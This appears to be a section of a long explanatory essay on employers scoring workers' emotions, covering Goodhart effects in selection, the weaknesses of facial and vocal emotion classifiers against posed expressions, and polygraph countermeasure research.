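Fast-food chains elsewhere attach harsher consequences to scores. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app that scores Domino's delivery drivers on their driving from 0 to 100 and displays the results on a leaderboard. One driver in Texas said managers write up anyone who scores below 85. Braking hard to avoid a collision lowers the score, so the driver felt forced to choose between a lower score and a greater risk of an accident. The app measures driving, not emotion, but a friendliness score could have similar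 consequences. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) reports that some restaurant systems score individual workers and that these scores can influence scheduling, discipline and job security. It also lists friendliness among the things the chains' technology can track. A later section uses game theory to examine how employers and workers respond to each other's tactics.

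### How much harm selection can do

The four types describe how a score goes wrong, but not how badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the gap between measure and goal, M − G, and what happens to the goal as someone selects higher and higher scores. They show that the harm depends heavily on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Most of their models assume that the gap is independent of the goal.

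If the gap has a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Selecting higher scores continues to select warmer workers, as in the table above, although the correlation between score and warmth among those selected falls slowly towards zero. If the gap instead has an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, and warmth has a maximum, average warmth rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further selection is useless but does no harm. Under a power law, in which large errors are more common still, average warmth rises and then falls, which they call a strong Goodhart effect.

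A cruder example shows how an employer can do worse by being more selective. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 workers and a program that measures warmth perfectly, except that a fault gives ten randomly chosen workers the maximum score. If the employer picks the top ten, it gets those ten, and their average warmth is that of the whole staff, 0. If it picks the top 100, it gets the same ten plus the 90 warmest of the others, and average warmth is about 1.6.

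El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law model is smoother but gives a similar result. Suppose that warmth ranges from 0 to 1, the employer accepts only scores above 10, and errors follow a power law with an exponent of 3.5, so that errors of at least x average about 1.67 times x. The coldest workers need an error of at least 10 to be accepted, and those accepted score 16.7 on average. The warmest workers need an error of only 9, and those accepted score 16 on average. Colder workers are less likely to be accepted, but those who are accepted score higher, so raising the cut-off favours them. As the cut-off rises further, the average warmth of accepted workers falls back to that of the whole staff. In this model it cannot fall any lower, because selection ends up random.

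A high correlation between a measure and its goal gives little protection if the errors have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, at a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their corresponding rule implies that, at a correlation of 0.99, an employer could select roughly one person in 50 billion before the score lost most of its value.

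Selection can do more harm if the gap depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average G can then fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of G. This happens in their example because the errors have the heaviest tails where G is lowest. Something similar could happen at the call centre if the unhappiest workers occasionally hid their mood behind an extreme show of cheerfulness, since the highest scores would then belong to miserable people.

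El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to maximise a user's satisfaction. The measure of satisfaction underestimates how far the user's stated preferences drift towards whatever the program has already shown. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available setting would have reached a true satisfaction of 56,539. The simulated user was not trying to manipulate anything. They say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. A later section covers experiments with AI systems trained on human approval.

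Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap and the goal, G, are independent. If both are normal and G varies more than the gap, selecting ever higher scores raises the average G without limit, even though the correlation between score and G among those selected falls to zero. They call this case benign. For high cut-offs, the average G of those selected is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the cut-off, where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of the gap and c is their covariance. With a = 2, b = 1 and no covariance, the fraction is two-thirds. It falls to 0.625 if c is 0.5, when warmer workers tend to get more favourable errors, and rises to 0.75 if c is −0.5.

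The paper's other example complicates the lesson about heavy tails. G has an exponential distribution and is linked to the gap so that large errors tend to occur when G is small. As the cut-off m rises, average G falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the gap's power law. A larger b means a lighter tail, so average G falls faster here when the tail is lighter. An employer would need to know how errors relate to feelings, as well as how large the errors can be.

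The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. The 2025 paper calls an effect strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal merely stays below its maximum. A power-law gap that is independent of warmth is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one. The theorems also describe what happens as scores rise without limit, and a score capped at 100 cannot do that. But a cap does not prevent the problem, as the faulty program shows.

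### Telling the types apart

In all four cases, people with high scores feel less friendly than their scores suggest. To find the cause, an employer could measure the same people again and compare their scores with other evidence, such as an anonymous questionnaire. High scores produced by luck will drop on the second measurement, while those produced by a script or a bonus will stay high for as long as the script or bonus is in place.

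Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures, which would average out some of the noise. This would help less if a single script or bonus raised all the measures at once.

| Type | Cause | Visible symptom | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection picks up noise along with warmth | Top scores drop when the program measures again | Averaging over time; expecting less of top scorers | Keeping the scoring secret |
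| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the old relationship fails | Score and questionnaire disagree mainly at the top | Testing the score on extreme cases; capping it | Repeating the measurement |
| Causal | The employer changes the process that produces the score | Scores jump when the order takes effect, and differences shrink | Withdrawing the order; measuring something it does not affect | Counting the words more accurately |
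| Adversarial | Workers pursue their own aims through the score | Scores climb once workers learn how the employer uses them, and may cluster just above a bonus threshold | Lowering the stakes; using signals that are harder to change | Averaging over time, if workers inflate every score |

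## How easily faces and voices can be faked for a classifier

An employer who expects workers to fake their emotions can look for signals that are harder to change. How hard it is to fake a facial expression depends on what the worker is trying to achieve. Suppose the call centre adds a webcam program that labels each worker's face as happy, sad, angry or neutral. If the centre pays a bonus for happy faces, a worker only has to produce the happy label to earn it. On a bad day she also has to hide her irritation to avoid the angry label. If the employer then buys software that sorts real smiles from posed ones, she has to pass for sincere as well. She can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, since a broad grin may earn the happy label and still look false.

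### How a program labels a face

Computer scientists call such a program a classifier because it sorts its inputs into categories. It finds the face in the picture, locates points such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to straighten and resize the image. Some programs then estimate which facial muscles have moved and infer an emotion from the combination. Others pass the image to a neural network that has learned from labelled examples which visual patterns go with each emotion. Both kinds score every label, and users normally take the label with the highest score.

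Programs that detect muscle movements usually rely on the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into small movements, such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the lips. Ekman (1988) explains that he and Friesen spent eight years developing it because no existing technique could separate smiles of enjoyment from smiles that masked negative emotions. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009) reports that people need over 100 hours of training to code by hand, and then about two hours for each minute of video.

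Littlewort and colleagues trained software to detect 20 of these movements. Their measure of accuracy is equivalent to showing the software two pictures, only one of which contains the movement, and counting how often it picks the right one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy averaged 93 per cent for posed faces and 77 per cent for spontaneous ones. For a lowered brow, it fell from 98 to 73 per cent. Of the 5,500 training pictures, 3,000 were spontaneous, so a shortage of natural examples cannot fully explain the gap. Spontaneous expressions were also weaker, and the people making them were talking and moving their heads.

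Posers also benefit from how training photographs are labeled. Developers don't know what the people in internet photographs felt, so they ask others to choose the emotion each picture seems to show. A classifier trained on those choices learns to predict which emotion observers would see in a face. Someone posing happiness is trying to make a face that observers would call happy, so the classifier is likely to label a competent pose as happy.

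### Posed faces and film stills

In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021) tested three commercial systems: Microsoft's Azure, Megvii's Face++ and Noldus's FaceReader. They used 1,246 laboratory photographs of people posing six emotions or a neutral face, and 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. The last column below combines their accuracy figures with the share of stills each system failed to process.

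| System | Correct on posed photographs | Correct on the film stills it processed | Stills not processed | Correct out of all stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 81% | 57% | 20% | 45% |
| Face++ | 79% | 32% | 0.5% | 32% |
| FaceReader | 97% | 31% | 74% | 8% |

The system that was most accurate on posed faces was nearly useless on the stills, partly because the researchers followed advice to discard images in which FaceReader had detected the face poorly. A program that labelled every still "happy" would have been right 19 per cent of the time.

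Happiness was the easiest emotion to convey. All three systems recognised at least 99 per cent of the posed happy faces, compared with 85, 48 and 42 per cent of the happy faces in the stills. Azure recognised only 46 per cent of the posed fearful faces, and Face++ 40 per cent. The call-centre worker's employer wants her to look happy, and if she smiles clearly at a well-placed camera, the software will almost certainly label her happy.

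Posing explains only part of the difference between the two sets of pictures. The stills also had worse lighting and more awkward camera angles, and people found them harder too, performing about as well as Azure overall. Human raters judged the stills more genuine than the laboratory photographs (5.64 compared with 4.00 on a seven-point scale), but the stills were acted too, and an actor in a frightening scene may feel calm. Küntzler and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people reacted spontaneously to pleasant and unpleasant scenes. The software's readings matched people's feelings about the pleasant scenes, but the researchers found no evidence that it could detect reactions to the unpleasant ones.

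Developers have tried to make training pictures more natural by collecting them from the internet. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked two popular collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB. They drew about 380 images from each and judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They counted an image as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a scene, a single-colour background, someone looking straight into the camera under what seemed to be artificial light, or a smile with parted lips but no raised cheeks.

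These percentages are rough. Khan and Stinson sampled each emotion equally, but happy faces dominate both collections. The true share of posed images could therefore be higher or lower. Their rule for smiles also depends on a marker of sincerity that other researchers dispute. But the other criteria would miss many posed pictures, such as a holiday snapshot where everyone smiled on request. A collection can easily contain many posed images even if its developers never asked anyone to pose.

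The audit also suggests that classifiers label the same smile differently depending on a person's race. Khan and Stinson tested classifiers, one trained on each collection, on a separate set of photographs. Of the white people labelled with a negative emotion such as anger or sadness, 23.4 per cent were smiling, compared with 33 per cent of the Black people and 37.7 per cent of the Southeast Asian people. Some of this gap could arise if the groups smiled at different rates in the photographs. If the gap does come from the classifiers, some workers would have to smile more broadly than others to get the same score.

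### Hiding a feeling

Classifiers make it easier to hide an emotion because they tend to label faint expressions neutral. Of the film stills that Azure labelled neutral, only 38 per cent were neutral according to the people who had compiled the collection. Human raters were less likely to label an emotional face neutral. A classifier will probably miss a worker's irritation if she shows it only faintly, whether or not she manages to smile.

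People who try to hide an emotion may not suppress it completely. Someone who meets a person they dislike may show a flash of disgust and then smile. *Hiding true emotions* (Iwasaki and Noguchi, 2016) tested whether the smile conceals the flash. Viewers saw faces in which the eyes briefly changed expression and the mouth then moved. The mouth movement stopped them from consciously noticing the change in the eyes, even when they were paying full attention to the eyes. It had no such effect when it came first. A smile is therefore more likely to deceive a human viewer if it comes after the flash.

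This trick exploits a limit of human vision, and Iwasaki and Noguchi tested only human viewers. Software that examines every frame of a video should not have that limit. But it would still have to recognise a faint, very short movement, and Küntzler and colleagues' results for subtle expressions give little reason to expect it to succeed.

### The smile that people supposedly cannot fake

Psychologists long hoped that a single muscle could reveal whether a smile was sincere. Every smile uses the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. In a Duchenne smile, the outer part of the muscle around the eye also contracts, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Ekman and his colleagues argued that this smile shows real enjoyment, because most people cannot contract the outer eye muscle deliberately. Krumhuber's doctoral thesis traces the claim about deliberate control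 to a 1980 study in which about 80 per cent of people could not contract the muscle at will.

Early evidence suggested that people can produce Duchenne smiles without feeling happy. In one of Ekman's own experiments, people watched films of amputations and burns while trying to convince an interviewer that they were enjoying something pleasant. They reported no happiness but still produced some Duchenne smiles. In other studies, people produced them after losing a game.

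In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) tested whether people can fake the eye-muscle movement of a Duchenne smile. A hidden camera filmed 32 students while they looked at jokes, a cartoon and funny film clips. The students then looked at dull pictures of objects and tried to smile so that a later viewer would think they were watching something funny, with a £10 prize for the most convincing smiler. Coders found the eye-muscle movement in 70 per cent of the spontaneous smiles and 83 per cent of the posed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students reported far less positive emotion when posing, so they had not just cheered themselves up.

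The posed Duchenne smiles were also more intense than the spontaneous ones, averaging 3.37 on a five-point scale compared with 2.85. This suggests that people may fake them by smiling very broadly, which pushes up the cheeks without separate control of the eye muscle.

Girard, Shandar and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, found further support for this explanation in 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people. The participants had heard a joke, improvised a silly song, sat near a dartboard while darts flew at it, or held a hand in ice water. Each standard deviation of extra eye movement went with 0.22 standard deviations more reported amusement, but this fell to 0.08, with a range of uncertainty that included zero, once the researchers allowed for the strength of the smile at the mouth. The strength of the mouth movement was a better guide to amusement, at 0.25. Most of the apparent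 link between eye movement and amusement therefore reflected how hard people were smiling. The eye muscle may still add something in broad smiles, where more eye movement did go with more amusement.

Fewer people produce a Duchenne smile when nobody asks them to be convincing. *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment by Gunnery, Hall and Ruben with 96 students. When the students acted out situations such as getting a good exam grade or an unwanted present, 28 per cent of their smiles were Duchenne smiles. When they had a photograph of a Duchenne smile to copy, 71 per cent of the students succeeded. The 28 per cent figure may be low because the students were not offered a prize or because they were not told to use their eyes. Either reason would make it a poor guide to what workers would do for a bonus.

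Gunnery and colleagues also found that the same students tended to produce Duchenne smiles in every part of the experiment, and these students said they could fake expressions in daily life. A program that rewards Duchenne smiles would therefore rank workers partly by how well they can control their faces.

#### What human judges noticed

A person who can move the right muscle may still produce a smile that looks insincere. Krumhuber and Manstead showed smiles from their experiment to 52 other students, who knew that some were posed. Within each muscle pattern, the researchers had chosen posed and spontaneous smiles of similar strength. The students rated each smile from 1 to 7.

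| Smile | How genuine it looked | How amused the person looked |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, eye muscle active, strong feeling | 4.83 | 4.66 |
| Spontaneous, eye muscle active, moderate feeling | 4.42 | 3.84 |
| Spontaneous, eye muscle inactive, moderate feeling | 3.47 | 2.56 |
| Posed, eye muscle active | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Posed, eye muscle inactive | 3.52 | 2.73 |

Judges rated people who posed a Duchenne smile as about as amused as people who were moderately amused, but less genuine. A classifier would therefore have labelled the posers amused. The judges must have noticed something other than the eye muscle or the strength of the smile, plausibly its timing. They also misjudged honest people, rating spontaneous smiles without the Duchenne eye movement as no more genuine than posed ones.

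Looking insincere may not hurt a faker much. In a trust experiment elsewhere in Krumhuber's thesis, 63 per cent of participants trusted a partner who gave a fake smile, and 30 per cent trusted a partner who did not smile.

### Timing in faked pain

The strongest evidence that software can catch fakers comes from expressions of pain. Littlewort and colleagues filmed 26 students as they held a forearm in water for a minute at a time. The water was mild the first two times, and the second time the students tried to convince an expert that they were in pain. The third time, the water was 3 °C, which was painful. When 170 untrained observers watched the videos and guessed whether the pain was real or faked, they were right 49 per cent of the time.

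The software's 20 movement detectors scored how strongly each movement appeared in every frame of a video. A second classifier then learned which patterns in those scores distinguished real pain from faked pain. It was right 88 per cent of the time on people who were not in its training data.

The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. The software scored 88 per cent at telling real from faked pain in pairs of videos, whereas the observers judged each video by itself, which is harder. In the standard statistical model of such judgements, 88 per cent on pairs corresponds to about 80 per cent on single videos. The students also faked pain before they had felt the cold water, so they had to imagine what it was like. Littlewort and colleagues recorded a second group in the opposite order but left it out of this analysis, because copying a pain one has just felt is a different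 task.

Bartlett and colleagues extended this work in 2014. Their abstract, which Discover Magazine reprinted, reports that the software distinguished real from faked pain with 85 per cent accuracy. Human observers did no better than chance at first and reached 55 per cent after training. UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* explains that real and faked pain involved the same muscles. The difference was in how the movements unfolded. The best cue was the opening and closing of the mouth, according to the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014). Fakers opened their mouths more regularly than people in real pain.

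Observers probably missed this regularity because noticing it means comparing many mouth openings over a whole minute, which software can do exactly and a person watching a grimace is unlikely to attempt. The usual theory would not have told anyone to look for it either. Researchers usually explain differences in timing by the separate nerve systems for voluntary and involuntary expressions, and Littlewort and colleagues describe involuntary movements as smoother and more consistent. That does not contradict the finding that faked expressions are too regular, since a real grimace could be smooth each time and still recur at irregular intervals. The software had to learn the cue from examples, and a different group of fakers might make a different mistake.

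### Detectors for posed smiles

Posed and spontaneous smiles also differ in timing. *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, a study of facial movement, found that the mouth widens faster and further in posed happiness than in spontaneous happiness. People make limited use of such cues. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports that people's accuracy at telling genuine from posed smiles was around 55 per cent in some studies and nearer 70 per cent in others.

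Recent software does much better on the standard collections of video. In *HadaSmileNet*, Hasan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with 225 measurements of how the lips, eyelids and cheeks move as a smile appears, peaks and fades. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the more common answer. The last column shows results after training only on UvA-NEMO, the largest collection.

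| Collection | Genuine and posed videos | Always giving the commoner answer | Trained and tested on the same collection | Trained on UvA-NEMO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-NEMO | 597 and 643 | 52% | 88.7% | |
| MMI | 138 and 49 | 74% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| SPOS | 66 and 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| BBC | 10 and 10 | 50% | 100% | 90.0% |

The near-perfect scores come from the small collections. BBC has only 20 videos, and SPOS has 14 posed smiles from seven people. In MMI, the genuine and posed smiles differ in resolution and frame rate, so a program trained there could learn to recognise the recording format. The program in the last column was trained on UvA-NEMO, so it could not have learned that shortcut. Yet it did better on all three unfamiliar collections than on new faces from UvA-NEMO, most likely because posed smiles in the small collections are easier to spot. The 88.7 per cent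 for UvA-NEMO is therefore probably the most realistic figure.

Even figures like that can be hard to reproduce. Pawlus, Smolka and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling deep and handcrafted features to assess smile genuineness*, retrained an earlier detector, RealSmileNet, with its developers' code. They got 74.4 per cent accuracy on UvA-NEMO, compared with the published 82.1. They noticed that the network fitted its training videos too closely, but they did not try to fix this. Their best method, which combined that network with measurements of muscle movement, reached 81.8 per cent.

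Timing contributes a good deal to these results. When Hasan and colleagues removed the measurements of duration, accuracy on UvA-NEMO fell from 88.7 to 83.2 per cent. Removing the cheek measurements lowered it to 81.9 per cent, while removing the lip measurements lowered it only to 87.6. Ekman may therefore have been right that the upper face helps separate posed from spontaneous smiles, but the detector uses how the upper face moves over time as well as whether the cheeks rise.

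An accuracy of 88.7 per cent would still be too low for an employer if most smiles at work were posed. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 smiles at the call centre are posed and 100 are spontaneous, and that the program errs equally often on both. It would classify about 89 of the spontaneous smiles and 102 of the posed ones as genuine, so more than half of the smiles classified as genuine would be posed.

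An expression can be both posed and felt. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* notes that posed and spontaneous expressions often mix, for instance when someone smiles at a memory. A worker who likes her caller may also smile on purpose because the caller can hear it in her voice. She isn't deceiving anyone, but a detector trained to find deliberate movement could still mark her down.

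### Voices

Voices have the same three problems. To sound warm, the worker can raise her pitch, vary it more, change her pace and choose friendlier words. Most speakers can control all of these, as they do when reading a story to a small child. She has less direct control over a tremble or small irregularities in how her vocal cords vibrate, but a cold, tiredness and age also affect those, so they are uncertain evidence of how she feels.

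Developers often train voice software on recordings of actors reading set sentences in a requested emotion, because the recordings are clean and the intended emotion is known. This software learns how actors perform an emotion, so, like a face classifier, it should label a good performance as that emotion.

Combining face, voice and words in one system makes faking harder if the worker has to manage each of them separately, but often she doesn't have to. Smiling changes the shape of the mouth and so the sound of the voice, and a person playing a friendly character tends to find friendly words. Agreement between the three is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. A mismatch is more informative, but a poor microphone or a sarcastic joke can also cause one.

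### Fakers who can practise

These experiments on faces were weak tests of the software, because the people faking were not trying to fool it. Krumhuber and Manstead's students could win £10 for convincing a person. The students in Littlewort and colleagues' pain experiment had one minute to persuade an imaginary expert. The people in the smile collections posed years before Hasan and colleagues built their detector, so they could not adapt to it. Software that is highly accurate against such fakers could be much less accurate against people who know what it measures.

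A call-centre worker would have far better opportunities to learn, because she would face the same program every day and could see which smiles scored well. If it penalised smiles that spread too quickly and too far, she could try smaller, slower ones and keep whatever worked. Aeon's training terminal already gives shop staff this kind of feedback, although it scores the quality of a smile and not its sincerity. Timing may be harder to learn than raising the corners of the mouth, particularly when the cue is irregularity, which people find hard to produce on purpose. An employer could slow the learning by keeping individual scores secret, but if the scores determined a monthly bonus, she could still learn something from each payment about which smiles had passed.

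## What polygraph research shows about controlling bodily signals

If workers can fake a smile and a warm voice, the call-centre employer may turn to a wristband that measures sweat, on the theory that nobody can sweat less at will. Polygraph (lie detector) researchers have been testing a version of this theory for decades. Their subjects know they are being recorded, know roughly what the examiner wants to find, and have a reason to hide it.

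A polygraph usually records relative blood pressure with a cuff on the upper arm, breathing with belts around the chest and abdomen, and how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating, with electrodes on the fingers or palm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, stresses that none of these signals is specific to lying. They can reflect fear, guilt, anger, excitement, or just attention to something important. An examiner therefore has to infer a reaction from the signals and then judge whether that reaction indicates a lie.

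### How the two main tests work

People's bodies differ so much that a strong reaction to "Did you take the money from the safe?" means little by itself. Examiners compare it with the same person's reactions to other questions.

In the comparison question test, the most widely used polygraph test, the examiner mixes relevant questions about the crime with comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as whether the person ever stole from someone who trusted them. Examiners design the comparison questions so that nearly everyone will lie or feel unsure. In theory, a guilty person reacts more to the relevant questions and an innocent person reacts more to the comparison questions. The test can fail because an accusation can alarm innocent people too. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist asked about espionage.

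The concealed information test depends on recognition instead of fear. The examiner might ask whether a murder victim wore a red, a yellow or a blue dress, and look for a stronger reaction to the true colour. Innocent people don't know which detail is true, so they should react most strongly to it only by chance. With six such questions of five options each, an innocent person has about a 1.7 per cent chance of reacting most to the true detail on four or more. The test works only if the examiner knows details that innocent people have not heard.

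Knowing about the measurement can make a polygraph more accurate. Examiners often begin with a demonstration in which the person picks a number, denies having picked it, and is then told that the machine detected the lie. Kircher, Packard and colleagues (2001) describe an experiment by Bradley and Janisse with 192 students, half of whom had committed a mock theft. The experimenters gave the students three card tests and told them that the machine had detected their lies on none, one, two or all three. The more lies students were told it had detected, the better skin resistance later separated the guilty from the innocent, but heart rate and pupil size showed no such effect. Guilty students presumably worried more when the machine seemed to work.

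Both tests do better than chance on people without special training. The National Research Council analysed 52 sets of laboratory results covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, which means a randomly chosen guilty person would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent one 86 per cent of the time. At cut-offs where about 10 per cent of innocent people were wrongly judged deceptive, the share of guilty people correctly identified ranged from 43 to 100 per cent across studies.

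### Why raising a reaction can work

Suppose an examiner rates each reaction from 0 to 10 and subtracts the rating for the relevant questions from the rating for the comparison questions. A clearly positive score counts as truthful, a clearly negative one as deceptive, and a score near zero as inconclusive. The table shows how a guilty person's score would change if she could control her reactions perfectly.

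| What she does | Comparison | Relevant | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | −3 | Deceptive |
| Suppresses only the relevant reaction | 3 | 0 | +3 | Truthful |
| Raises only the comparison reaction | 9 | 6 | +3 | Truthful |
| Suppresses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | Inconclusive |
| Raises everything | 9 | 9 | 0 | Inconclusive |

The rule uses only the difference between the two reactions, so raising one works as well as suppressing the other. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) explain in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* that a countermeasure has to reverse the expected difference, and that one affecting all questions equally can at worst produce an inconclusive result.

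People can probably produce an extra bodily reaction more easily than they can suppress one. Most specialists believe that people cannot reduce their reactions to relevant questions, although the National Research Council found no study that had tested this. People can add a reaction through effort, discomfort or an exciting thought. The same reasoning applies to the concealed information test, where the true detail stands out only if reactions to the false ones are weak. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, countermeasures have worked best when people created or strengthened reactions to the false details.

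The few experiments with drugs fit this account. In one small study, the tranquilliser meprobamate made concealed information harder to detect. A later study found no effect from the same dose, or from diazepam or the beta-blocker propranolol. A drug that dampens every reaction may still leave the strongest one standing out.

### Experiments with trained volunteers

Most of these experiments use a mock crime. Researchers have some volunteers steal something, such as an envelope of money, while others steal nothing, and usually offer a reward for passing the test. The researchers then know who is lying, which they rarely know for certain in real cases.

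*The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982) tested 48 students and found that teaching some of them a physical countermeasure and when to use it did not change how often the examiner misclassified them. Later experiments by the same research group found large effects. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (1994), Honts, Raskin and Kircher recruited 120 people from the general public, 20 innocent and 100 guilty, and trained 80 of the guilty to use either a physical or a mental countermeasure during the control questions. About half of those trained defeated the test, and the two kinds of countermeasure worked equally well. Both were hard to detect by observation or with instruments.

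*Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) examined 65 people from four mock-crime experiments who had received no such training. Evaluators misjudged 3 per cent of them and were undecided on 17 per cent. Those figures include innocent people, so they are not directly comparable with the 50 per cent who beat the test after training, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

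Some researchers hoped that the concealed information test would be harder to beat. Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, tested a physical and a mental countermeasure in an experiment with 40 people. The physical one reduced the test's accuracy and the mental one reduced it less, so they concluded that the test had "no special immunity" to countermeasures.

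Later work showed that countermeasures affect some signals more than others. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two studies in which mental countermeasures made skin conductance less informative but had no effect on a measure of breathing. *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test* (2016) compared 60 guilty participants, some of whom used physical or mental countermeasures, with 20 innocent ones. Skin conductance was more vulnerable than heart rate or breathing, and blinks and eye fixations were even more vulnerable. A score that combined skin conductance, heart rate and breathing still separated the guilty from the innocent, and remained fairly stable when the guilty used mental countermeasures.

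Skin conductance's vulnerability is a problem for examiners because it is normally the best single signal in this test. Kircher and colleagues report that examiners and computer models also give it the most weight in polygraph decisions generally. But the most vulnerable signal varies by test. In the 1994 experiment, which used comparison questions, countermeasures affected the cardiovascular measures most.

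Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, review several of these experiments and note that countermeasures weakened the link between knowledge and score, but guilty people who used them still reacted more to the true details than innocent people did. They also object that experimenters had told participants which items to act on, whereas real suspects decide for themselves. In their own experiment, 120 students playing a murderer were told that giving false answers to neutral items would confuse the machine, and could do so as often as they liked. Willingness to interfere with the measurement seems to vary with personality, as students who scored higher on narcissism or thought themselves better liars gave more false answers. Results were mixed on whether these answers changed their bodily reactions.

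Some researchers now measure brain waves instead of sweat, in particular the P300, an electrical response that occurs when a person recognises something significant. People can interfere with this too. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that a version designed to resist countermeasures still detects more than 80 per cent of guilty people trained to beat it, compared with more than 90 per cent normally. At first, the trained people's slower responses gave them away, but researchers later changed the training to remove this clue.

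### What the examiners reply

Defenders of the polygraph point out that people rarely succeed without coaching. In the 1988 study, 60 per cent of guilty participants said they had tried something, most often relaxing or controlling their breathing, but this had no effect on the verdicts. Both tactics tend to affect all questions alike, so the scoring rule may explain why they failed. Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information does not affect the validity of a comparison question test*, gave half of their 40 participants a book on the test and its countermeasures a week beforehand. The book made no significant difference, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

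Trying to control bodily signals during a polygraph test may backfire for innocent people. In a 2001 experiment with 192 people, Honts and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the guilty and 46 per cent of the innocent had tried at least one countermeasure, for a bonus of one dollar. The guilty gained nothing from it. Innocent people who tried countermeasures averaged a score of −3.91, compared with +4.55 for those who did not, and lower scores indicate deception. But participants chose for themselves whether to try countermeasures, so the attempts may not have caused the lower scores. Innocent people who were already nervous may have both reacted strongly to the relevant questions and made more effort to control themselves. In *Spontaneous countermeasures during polygraph examinations*, Otter-Henderson and Honts (2001) found no harm to innocent people in a simulated job screening, where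 30 per cent of truthful applicants and 77.5 per cent of deceptive ones had tried countermeasures.

Examiners also say that they can spot countermeasures. In Japan, where police use the concealed information test, examiners watch for sighs, sniffs and frequent movements and tell the person to stop, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*. Pressure sensors in the chair and floor might reveal less obvious movements. But when three instructors from the American military's polygraph school rated how likely it was that each person in the 2001 experiment had used a countermeasure, their ratings had no relationship with what people reported doing, and the instructors barely agreed with each other. They judged 44 times that someone had used a countermeasure, and 21 of those judgments were about innocent people.

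American agencies may treat a suspected countermeasure like a failed test. If ten of 10,000 employees were spies, and people tried countermeasures at the rates found in the 2001 experiment, about 4,600 innocent employees and nine spies would try them. Even perfect detection of countermeasures would therefore mostly catch innocent people. Real rates may be quite different, because employees could lose their careers, whereas participants in the experiment could lose a dollar.

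### The 2003 judgement and the dispute since

The National Research Council reviewed the polygraph research while the US Department of Energy was screening its laboratory staff for spies. It concluded that people can consciously alter every signal a polygraph records, and that the research gave enough reason to worry that they could learn to do so successfully. It considered the test too inaccurate for screening employees even if nobody used countermeasures.

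The Council was less certain about how well countermeasures work in practice. Most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues, and the Council wanted other laboratories to confirm their results. Volunteers had received very little training, and the examiners were often research assistants. No experiment had studied highly motivated people with extensive training, or examiners who systematically tried to detect and deter countermeasures. Countermeasures could therefore work better or worse in practice than in the laboratory.

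Researchers still disagree about the polygraph's accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) argues that the technique's scientific basis remains weak and its error rate unknown. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 sets of results and found a correlation of 0.69 between guilt and verdict. Handler works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

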